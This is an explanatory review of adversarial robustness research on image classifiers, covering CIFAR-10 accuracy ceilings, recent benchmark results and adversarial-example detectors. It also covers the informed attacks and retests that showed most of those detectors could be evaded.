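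A ceiling would make sense if some attacks changed what a picture shows. To check, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images that the best network misclassified under AutoAttack, first in altered form and then clean. They named the original class for about 64% of the altered images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

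The study also used answers from GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had, for example, drawn a dog's features over a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

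Those 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. The paper's figure of about 10% is the average human error rate, which is higher partly because the participants also misclassified some of the clean images, a few of which are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. The close match with the plateau is therefore partly a coincidence.

Three colleagues who already knew the dataset are a very small sample, and the assumption that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images is generous. The AutoAttack images were also optimised to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might make more of the images invalid, which would lower the human score.

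However, a classifier may still be able to label an image that misleads people. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are too far apart for an attacker to turn one into another within the usual budget, so an altered image keeps some trace of its original. The network that Amini and colleagues tested resisted attacks on over 93% of its training images, which is above the supposed ceiling. It probably memorised them, so this doesn't prove that 93% is possible on new images, but it does suggest that human perception is not a strict limit on the benchmark. The study's more secure result is that changes within a budget of 8/255 do not always preserve an image's label.

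### The record since 2024

The best RobustBench entry that Bunzel lists is a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues made it without any further training. They added a filter before each activation function, the step that makes a network nonlinear. For each channel of the network, the filter uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values seen on the training set, and changes a new value a as follows:

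a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and otherwise stays the same.

If μ is 0.3, σ is 1 and α is 0.2, every value between 0.1 and 0.5 becomes 0.3. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The filter must stay narrow because a wide one can lower accuracy. On another leading network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy against one attack from 73.87% to 74.74%, while α = 0.5 lowered it to 72.37%.

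A filter that flattens small changes also removes their gradients, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They report that gradient-free attacks also became less successful, and that an adaptive attack reduced the gain only slightly. But the record depends on a 1.57-point improvement from a technique that is known to often make networks look more robust than they are, so the unmodified network's 73.71% is the safer figure.

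Bunzel's entries end in 2024, and later results do not seem to be higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench, apparently leaving out the modified version. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result, published in February 2026, is 72.03%.

Huang and colleagues were after a more efficient use of diffusion models. To remove noise from a picture, such a model has to compute an internal description of what the picture shows. Their method trains the classifier to produce a similar description of the attacked image:

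1. The usual attack alters a training image, and the classifier computes its internal representation of the result.
2. A diffusion model with fixed weights receives the original image with a little noise added, along with its label. The method reads out the model's internal representation.
3. A small extra network translates the classifier's representation into the diffusion model's format.
4. Training minimises the usual adversarial loss minus 1.2 times the cosine similarity of the two representations.

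The diffusion model and the translator are needed only for training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. Without generated images, the method raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 50 million generated images and a transformer network, the gain in robust accuracy was only 0.72 points, from 71.31% to 72.03%. Using the diffusion model in this way therefore seems to provide some of the same benefit as using it to generate images.

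To test whether any network trained on noisy images would work as well, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy was 64.09% with the diffusion model, 63.35% with no guidance and 62.62% with the replacement network. Evidently, a network learns features from generating images that it does not learn from classifying them.

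### A geometric explanation for the remaining gap

Salvatore and colleagues argue that robust networks still fail because they accept far too many inputs as examples of each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

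They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 2. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10. Another estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

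A set that fills nearly all dimensions passes close to almost every point. If the "cat" inputs formed such a set, a picture of a dog would always have one nearby. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, each added dimension lowers the average squared distance from a random image to the set by about one sixth.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, which lie further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Most samples looked like noise, but people could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer in samples from a few classes in the most robust networks, where the ratio was around 100. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

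The sampling method may explain part of this correlation. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their dimension stays high. With a robust network, the search has to move further from the noise, which gives the samples more structure. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how easily the network's answer changes, which robust accuracy also measures.

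The threshold of 0.9 also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. Ordinary networks often assign their correct answers a probability of 0.95 or more, while robust networks typically assign theirs 0.6 to 0.7. For a robust network, the set therefore consists of inputs that it classifies with higher confidence than most real photographs, so the set's dimension may not reflect how the network behaves on real photographs.

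The distances are also hard to connect to real attacks. For the most robust networks, the average squared distance from a random image to the set was about 600, and starting from a photograph made it only slightly smaller. A budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3, yet attacks within it still succeed on more than a quarter of images. An attacker only needs to push the image just across the nearest boundary, not make the network 90% confident of a particular class, and the dimension of the set is a poor guide to how close that boundary is.

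Salvatore and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they bring the set of accepted inputs closer to real pictures. If so, training could aim directly for a lower dimension instead of relying on more images. None of the 18 networks was trained with that aim, so an experiment that lowers the dimension and measures robust accuracy would test whether the lower dimension causes higher accuracy.

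## A detector attached to an image classifier

The best adversarially trained networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and only has to recognise that someone has altered the image. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues built one of the earliest learned detectors for a deep image classifier in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017).

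Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind. A machine that detects a manipulated image can stop acting autonomously, call a person and warn them of a possible attack. A face recognition system could ask a guard to check the visitor's identity. The researchers also point out that a classifier often has to show its predictions to users, who may include attackers, while the detector's output can stay inside the system. But if the system visibly stops whenever the detector flags an image, attackers learn which images were flagged, though not the detector's exact score or gradient.

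### How the detector works

The classifier was a 32-layer residual network, a common design for image recognition. Metzen and colleagues trained it on 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used the other 5,000 to choose the best version, which classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They then built the detector in four steps.

1. Freeze the classifier's weights.
2. Alter each of the 45,000 training images with one chosen attack. Label the originals 0 and the altered copies 1.
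3. Attach a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's inner layers. It receives that layer's values and outputs p_adv, the estimated probability that the image is adversarial.
4. Train this small network for 20 epochs to match the labels, with the usual logarithmic loss.

The classifier's weights are frozen, so adding the detector doesn't change its predictions. The system loses clean accuracy only when the detector wrongly flags an image that the classifier labels correctly.

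Against most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer of the classifier. Metzen and colleagues explain that the features there are already fairly abstract, but the layer still has the full resolution of the image. Against one attack, DeepFool, a later layer worked best.

### Detection rates on CIFAR-10

The experiments used three kinds of attack. The first was the fast gradient sign method. The second took ten small steps, much like PGD without the random start, and had ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions. The third was DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats this until the label changes. Because it stops there, its changes to the image are very small.

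For the first two attacks, the ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 1/255 to 4/255 and the ℓ2 budgets from about 0.08 to 0.31. These budgets are smaller than is now usual for CIFAR-10, and people could not see the changes, but they were large enough to defeat an undefended classifier. The detector was more than 80% accurate whenever an attack reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate when an attack reduced it below 10%. Larger budgets caused more misclassifications but also made the altered images easier to detect.

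Metzen and colleagues call the detector's accuracy "detectability" and measure it on a test set containing every test image once in original and once in altered form. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%. This single number combines two rates:

detectability = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

A detectability of 80% could therefore mean that the detector catches 80% of altered images and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones, or that it catches 61% and wrongly flags 1%. The paper does not report the two rates separately. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images, and these false alarms were unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the system's clean accuracy would fall from 91.3% to about 73%. That is well below the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which classifies every image.

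### Attacks missing from the training set

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on larger ones, but those trained on large changes often missed small ones. A detector trained on the ten-step attack could recognise the weaker single-step attack, but one trained on the single-step attack failed to recognise the ten-step attack. Detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against other attacks.

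Metzen and colleagues repeated the test on larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They used 10,000 training images, 500 test images and a different classifier, VGG16. The table gives the detector's accuracy for each combination of training and test attack.

| Trained on | Single-step | Ten-step, ℓ∞ | Ten-step, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
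| Ten-step, ℓ∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Ten-step, ℓ2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Here the detectors trained on DeepFool were the most versatile, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This holds for most of the table, but because the DeepFool results differ between datasets, a defender cannot rely on results from one dataset to choose the best training attack for another.

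One detector did no better than chance even against the attack it was trained on, the ten-step ℓ2 attack with its smallest budget, which changed each colour value by only about 1/255 on average. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget had 78% accuracy on these smaller changes, so they were detectable, and the first detector failed because of how it was trained.

Metzen and colleagues think detection is possible because attacks change images in regular ways. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and an attack moves them slightly out of it towards a nearby boundary between labels. A detector can learn to recognise the directions of these moves if the attack chooses consistently among the possible changes. An attacker could avoid this by choosing more randomly, and Metzen and colleagues suggest studying such attacks in future work.

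### Training the detector against an informed attacker

The attackers in these tests targeted only the classifier. Metzen and colleagues also considered an informed attacker with access to the parameters and gradients of both networks. This attacker tries to maximise

(1 − σ)·J_cls(x, y) + σ·J_det(x, 1).

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, and J_det is the detector's loss when the correct verdict is "altered". Raising J_cls pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, and raising J_det pushes p_adv towards zero. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The attacker ignores the detector when σ = 0 and the classifier when σ = 1. In the latter case, the attacker can keep p_adv low by leaving the image unchanged, so the test counts only altered images that the classifier gets wrong.

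At each step, the attack changes the colour values by

α·[(1 − σ)·sign(∇ₓJ_cls) + σ·sign(∇ₓJ_det)],

with α = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 255, and keeps the total change to each value within 1. Suppose σ is 0.3. Where the two gradients have the same sign, the value moves by 0.25 and reaches the limit after four steps. Where they differ, it moves by only 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1 and needs ten steps. The attack therefore favours changes that work against both networks.

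The original detector failed against this attack. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy was below 30% and the detector's fell close to 50%, little better than guessing.

To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues trained it on the informed attacker's images:

1. Take a batch of training images and select each one for alteration with a probability of one half.
2. Draw σ at random between 0 and 1, and attack the frozen classifier and the current detector together.
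3. Update the detector to tell the altered images from the others, then repeat with a new batch and new attacks.

This is adversarial training applied to the detector. Drawing σ at random prevents the detector from specialising in one balance between the attacker's two aims. Training converged without careful tuning, although Metzen and colleagues had worried that the attacker and the detector might keep adapting to each other without settling.

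The hardened detector's accuracy was above 70% for every σ tested. That is a substantial recovery from near chance, but still a weak defence. If ordinary and altered images count equally, a detector with 70% accuracy could miss 30% of the altered images and wrongly flag 30% of the ordinary ones.

The experiment used a single budget of 1/255 and the same attack in training and testing, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work against a different attack. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the hardened system may have fewer weak spots, and that the remaining ones may be irregular and hard for gradient-based attacks to find. The second possibility is a form of gradient masking, which would inflate the measured accuracy. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) mentions a later method that also applies adversarial training to detectors attached to a classifier's inner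 features.

### An extra label for altered images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, made detection part of the classifier. They first used a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with the training data. The test often needed about 50 altered inputs to detect an attack reliably, and it could not identify which inputs in a mixed batch were altered. They therefore retrained the classifier with an extra "outlier" label, using two ordinary inputs for every altered one.

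On MNIST, the retrained network flagged over 99% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with budgets of 0.2 or more. It flagged 83.8% of digits altered by the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels instead of the whole image. Retraining lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of ordinary digits.

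How well the network generalised again depended on which attack it was trained on. After training on JSMA, it flagged 96.6% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.275, but after training on the fast gradient sign method, it flagged only 9.6% of digits altered by JSMA. The defence was also much weaker on a set of Android apps. Retraining barely changed the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, which stayed at about 92%. JSMA still evaded the malware classifier, although it had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3.

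### A separate network for the raw image

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network on the images themselves, without using the classifier's inner features. It told clean images from altered ones with over 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But a CIFAR-10 detector trained on single-step changes of 0.03 failed almost completely on smaller ones:

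| Budget of the attack | Clean images accepted | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.96% | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.30% |

Detectors trained on the fast gradient sign method also missed JSMA images, and vice versa, but training on both attacks together gave over 99% accuracy on each.

Gong and colleagues also tried to disguise altered images by attacking the detector, but it still flagged them. They concluded that such disguises are difficult. However, the detector also flagged almost every clean image that they had altered only to fool it, which suggests that the attack on the detector left the kind of trace it had learned to recognise. A less conspicuous attack would have been a better test.

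### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, wanted a detector that would be hard to attack through its gradient. Like Metzen and colleagues, they used the classifier's inner values, but they took them from a late layer and rounded each to one of two or four levels. This gives a code c for each image. A support vector machine then compares the code with stored examples:

f(c) = Σ αᵢyᵢ·exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2s²) + b.

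Here cᵢ is a stored code, yᵢ records whether it came from an ordinary or an altered image, αᵢ is its learned weight, b is a constant and s sets how quickly a stored code loses influence with distance. Suppose the codes consist of zeros and ones and s is 1. A difference of two places between a stored code and the input's code multiplies the stored code's weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and a difference of twenty places multiplies it by e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. The score is almost flat far from every stored code, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. Rounding also makes the attack harder because the code changes only in jumps.

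Lu and colleagues added a check on the classifier's confidence. They divided the second-highest label probability by the highest and, on CIFAR-10, rejected the image if the ratio exceeded 0.25. If the classifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 20%, the ratio is 0.33 and the system rejects the image. This works well against DeepFool, which stops altering an image just after it crosses a decision boundary, where the top two probabilities are still close.

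The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector, so lower figures are better for the defender. The attacks targeted both networks.

| Attack | Metzen design | SafetyNet | Metzen design with confidence check | SafetyNet with confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 20.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| ℓ2 | 12.3% | 18.7% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
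| Single-step | 1.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepFool | 96.2% | 22.0% | 35.4% | 8.3% |

Without the confidence check, SafetyNet was clearly better than the Metzen design only against DeepFool, and it did worse against two of the other attacks. On ImageNet, it did better against every attack tested. Lu and colleagues also found that it generalised better to attacks missing from the training set.

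The results with the confidence check are probably too favourable, because the attacks targeted the classifier and the detector but apparently not the check. An informed attacker could try to pass the check by making the classifier more confident in the wrong label. SafetyNet also relies on gradient masking, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They tried replacing the jumps with a smooth approximation, and their attacks still mostly failed, but *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) later produced altered MNIST digits that evaded a SafetyNet detector.

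### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are altered. Its detector catches 90% of the altered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and misses 10 attacks. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At one minute per alarm, a person would need 168 hours to check them all.

On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and altered inputs, the same detector would have 94.5% accuracy, and about 99% of its alarms would be genuine. Such test sets hide the problem because attacks are usually much rarer in practice.

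The next table applies published rates to the same million inputs. The figures for the Metzen design come from Carlini and Wagner, who tested it with a stronger attack.

| Defence | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network, CIFAR-10, budget 0.03 | 99.97% | 0.04% | 100 | 400 |
| Separate network, CIFAR-10, budget 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.04% | 0 | 400 |
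| Extra label, MNIST | 84–100% | 0.5% | 84–100 | 5,000 |
| SafetyNet's confidence check alone, CIFAR-10 | 44–63% | 7.2% | 44–63 | 72,000 |
| Metzen design, CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 81% | 28% | 81 | 280,000 |

The rates in the table come from different attacks and datasets, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. But even the detector with the lowest false positive rate would raise four false alarms for every true alarm.

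The right threshold for p_adv depends on how common attacks are. A threshold of 0.5 suits the training set, where half of the images are altered. If p_adv is accurate for such a set, an output of 0.99 means that the evidence favours "altered" by 99 to 1. When only one input in 10,000 is altered, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so the input is still almost certainly ordinary. For an alarm to be more likely true than false at this attack rate, p_adv must exceed 0.9999.

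The best threshold also depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the detector should flag an input whenever the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 1,000. If one input in 10,000 is altered, the threshold should be about 0.91. This calculation requires an estimate of how common attacks are, and attackers can change their frequency at any time.

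It also assumes that ordinary inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested this in particle physics with a detector trained only on simulated collisions. On real collisions recorded by the CMS experiment at CERN in 2012, the detector recognised about 80% of clean events even at thresholds above 0.8, but wrongly flagged some of the rest as adversarial. A defender should therefore measure the false positive rate on ordinary inputs from actual use before choosing a threshold.

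## Ten detectors tested against informed attackers

Most of the detection rates in the early papers came from attacks that targeted only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner tested whether the detectors also worked against an attacker trying to evade them. They attacked all ten methods from the first seven papers that proposed detectors for adversarial images, with up to three levels of knowledge about each detector, from none to full access. They rebuilt seven of the ten methods because the original researchers had not released their code.

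Three of the methods train a network to recognise altered images. Grosse and colleagues add an extra label to the classifier, Gong and colleagues train a separate network, and Metzen and colleagues train a detector on the classifier's inner layers. Three other methods use principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary most. Two apply other statistical tests. Of the last two, one blurs the image and the other switches off random parts of the classifier, both on the theory that the classifier's answer changes more easily when the image has been altered.

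The attack in the study looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. A useful detector should either make this search fail or force the attacker to make a larger change. Without a detector, the average change was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values in a range of width 1.

### Attackers who do not know about the detector

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had claimed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. The original tests had often used weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method.

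The Grosse and Gong detectors passed this test on MNIST. After training on the stronger attack, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new altered digits, respectively. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% of altered images but wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary ones. Gong and colleagues had reported over 99% accuracy against single-step attacks on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner found that Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simple attacks. The rates given earlier, 81% detection with 28% false positives, were for the stronger attack.

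One of the methods using principal components placed a series of simple detectors along the classifier's layers and accepted an image only if all of them did. Its designers reported that the first detector caught 80% of altered images with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack on MNIST, that detector caught 62% of altered images and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary digits. Because each additional detector added false alarms, the whole series rejected 92% of ordinary digits on MNIST and 98% of ordinary images on CIFAR-10.

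### Informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods when they had full access. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple data. The table shows the average size of a successful change to an input for five of the methods.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
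| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Inner-layer detector (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Comparison with training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Random parts switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |

The attacks on the detectors of Grosse and Gong succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, these two detectors increased the change an attacker had to make to an image by less than 5%. The Metzen detector increased it by 34%, to 0.227, but a change of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each colour value by only about one step out of 255. People could not tell the altered images from the originals.

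The fourth method in the table compares an image's inner features with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if its features are unusual. On CIFAR-10, it was useless even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because 80% of the altered images had more typical features than their originals.

The last method runs the classifier many times with different parts switched off and flags the image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They found their attack had been poorly designed, and a revised version succeeded 98% of the time. A defender who had tried only the first version could have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust. Even so, this was the only method Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times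 as large, although they were still invisible.

Keeping the parameters secret added little protection. To simulate an attacker who knows only the design, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one system on each half, and used attacks built on one against the other. Against the extra-label detector of Grosse and colleagues, 98% of attacks on MNIST succeeded, with an average change of 5.3. The same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended classifier, with an average change of 5.1. Not knowing the parameters made the attack harder, but the detector accounted for almost none of the added difficulty.

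### Two networks as one classifier

A CIFAR-10 classifier returns one of ten labels. Adding a detector gives the system an eleventh possible response, refusal. The two networks together therefore form one larger classifier, which can have adversarial inputs of its own. An attacker needs a nearby image for which this larger classifier returns any of the nine wrong labels. The detector blocks some images that would fool the original classifier, but usually not all of them.

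A high detection rate can hide this, because it covers only the images that a particular attack produces. Suppose a detector flags 98% of the harmful versions of a photograph, and its verdicts on different versions are independent. An attacker who can test 100 versions before using one has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes. Similar versions tend to get similar verdicts, so random attempts would succeed less often. But an attacker with full access can use the detector's gradient to work out how to lower its score instead of guessing.

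Detectors built from neural networks have the same weakness as the classifiers they protect, which explains why Carlini and Wagner found them to be among the least effective of the ten. A robust detector may still be possible, since adversarial training makes ordinary classifiers partly robust and might do the same for detectors. Metzen and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on their detector, but Carlini and Wagner apparently tested only the ordinary version, which was trained on a fixed set of altered images.

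### Traces of particular attacks

A detector can end up learning a quirk of one dataset, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's did with MNIST. It relied on a difference between altered and ordinary digits in their last principal components, which normally hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, but the usual attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

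The detector had picked up a real difference, but it came from the dataset and from attacks that were not designed to leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that all adversarial images share and ordinary images lack. The early detectors' failures against attacks they had not been trained on fit this conclusion.

### Rules for testing a detector

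Carlini and Wagner drew up five rules from the study:

- Test with the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign method is acceptable as a first check only.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it.
- Report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, and include at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.
- Use more than MNIST, because several methods that worked there failed on CIFAR-10.
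- Publish the code.

Later guidance made the second rule more precise. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack should come after the defence is completely specified. If the defenders then change anything, they need a new attack, just as a researcher who adjusts a model after seeing its test results needs new test data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences and they may work badly against a new one. It argues that a test with an unaware attacker has very little value, except to show that a defence fails even against that attacker.

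### Combining detectors

If each detector catches some attacks, several together might catch nearly all of them. In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Defenses* by running informed attacks on three combined defences. The team, which included Carlini, had not designed any of the components.

One combination rejected a CIFAR-10 image if Gong's detector, Metzen's detector or the comparison with training images flagged it. The average change needed to evade detection rose 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes remained invisible.

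To find out why the combination helped so little, He and colleagues built attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two.

| Attack built against | Evades Gong | Evades Metzen | Evades comparison with training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Comparison with training images | 21% | 18% | 100% |

About half of the attacks that evaded either neural detector also evaded the other, even though they weren't designed to. The two detectors therefore miss many of the same adversarial images, which makes it easier for an attacker to find one that evades all three detectors at once.

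Feature squeezing, another of the defences, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. The two copies were designed to work together, since reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against simple attacks, but an attack by He and colleagues evaded it for every image they tried. On MNIST, the average change needed to evade it was 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone.

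On CIFAR-10, the attack defeated the combination with an average change of 0.601, compared with 0.945 for colour reduction alone. The combination is unlikely to be easier to defeat, because an image that passes the combined check must usually also fool the classifier on the copy with fewer colours. More likely, the search against colour reduction missed smaller changes that would have worked. The average changes in such studies are therefore upper estimates of what an attacker needs, so the detectors may be weaker than they look.

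### Rejection from several layers

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, combined information from several layers of a network without training on altered images. In the last layer, even a slightly altered image can look just like an ordinary image of the wrong class, but earlier layers may still show that it is unusual.

Their method trains a support vector machine on each of three layers to recognise the ordinary classes. A fourth combines their scores into a final score for each class. These final scores fall as an image's features move away from those of the training images. If the highest is below a threshold, the system rejects the image.

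Sotgiu and colleagues tested the method themselves, with an informed attack they designed for it. They raised the ℓ2 budget step by step to find where the defence fails.

The method was slightly more accurate under attack than a similar one that uses only the last layer, and its accuracy fell more gradually. Both failed against larger changes, which made altered images indistinguishable from ordinary ones in every layer the methods examined. The threshold also rejected 10% of ordinary images, while Carlini and Wagner wanted detectors compared at a rate of 1%.

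In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) built on this method by processing each layer's output further before checking it. In their own tests, also with 10% of ordinary images rejected, the detector caught at least 89.8% of the images from most attacks, but averaged only about 65% for PGD. Against attacks that make the classifier highly confident in a wrong label, they report full robustness on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10. Four years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had warned about this kind of gap between the two datasets.

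### The retests of 2020 and 2021

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against informed attackers, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including several with detectors, and reduced the robustness of all thirteen to well below what the original papers had claimed.

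One detector, "The Odds are Odd", measures how far the classifier's top-scoring label leads the others, then adds random noise to the image and measures the lead again. Suppose the lead falls from 5 to 4.5 on an ordinary image and from 12 to 3 on an altered one. A rule that flags any drop of more than 2 would separate them. The detector's designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Their tests included an attack that took the noise into account, but that attack still produced images that the classifier labelled with unusually high confidence.

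Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that standard attacks either stop just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the classifier's answer, or continue until the classifier is abnormally confident. An informed attacker can avoid both signs by producing images that resemble ordinary ones in the classifier's confidence and its response to noise. When the researchers did this, the detection rate fell to zero. A more computationally intensive version of the detector, which ran the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image, did no better.

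Another of the thirteen combined an unusually complicated classifier with a detector. An attack that ignored the detector was already fairly successful, and the detector caught only 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. An attack on both parts succeeded 99% of the time. The attacks in the original tests probably failed because the system was complicated enough to hinder them, which is easy to mistake for robustness.

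No single attack worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot automate such tests. This makes detectors harder to evaluate than ordinary classifiers, for which AutoAttack provides a common minimum test.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) retested four more detectors that nobody had yet broken. The attacker had full access and had to produce a particular wrong label without being flagged. The table gives success rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

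| Detector | Dataset | Success in the original tests | Retest, 5% false positives | Retest, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 54% |

The honeypot defence gives the classifier weak spots that should attract attacks, so that the attacks leave a recognisable pattern in its inner values. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's inner values, much like the Metzen detector. Sensitivity inconsistency compares the classifier's answer with that of a second network that sees a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, using a technique for finding hidden messages in pictures.

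At a budget of 8/255, all four attacks succeeded every time when the detectors had a 5% false positive rate. Even when the detectors rejected half of all ordinary images, which would make them useless in practice, between 62% and 98% of attacks succeeded. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version of that detector.

Carlini co-wrote all of these retests, so they are less independent than retests by separate teams would be. But the original designers often checked the results. In the 2020 study, twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in 2021 the designers of the honeypot and dense-layer detectors confirmed that the altered images evaded detection.

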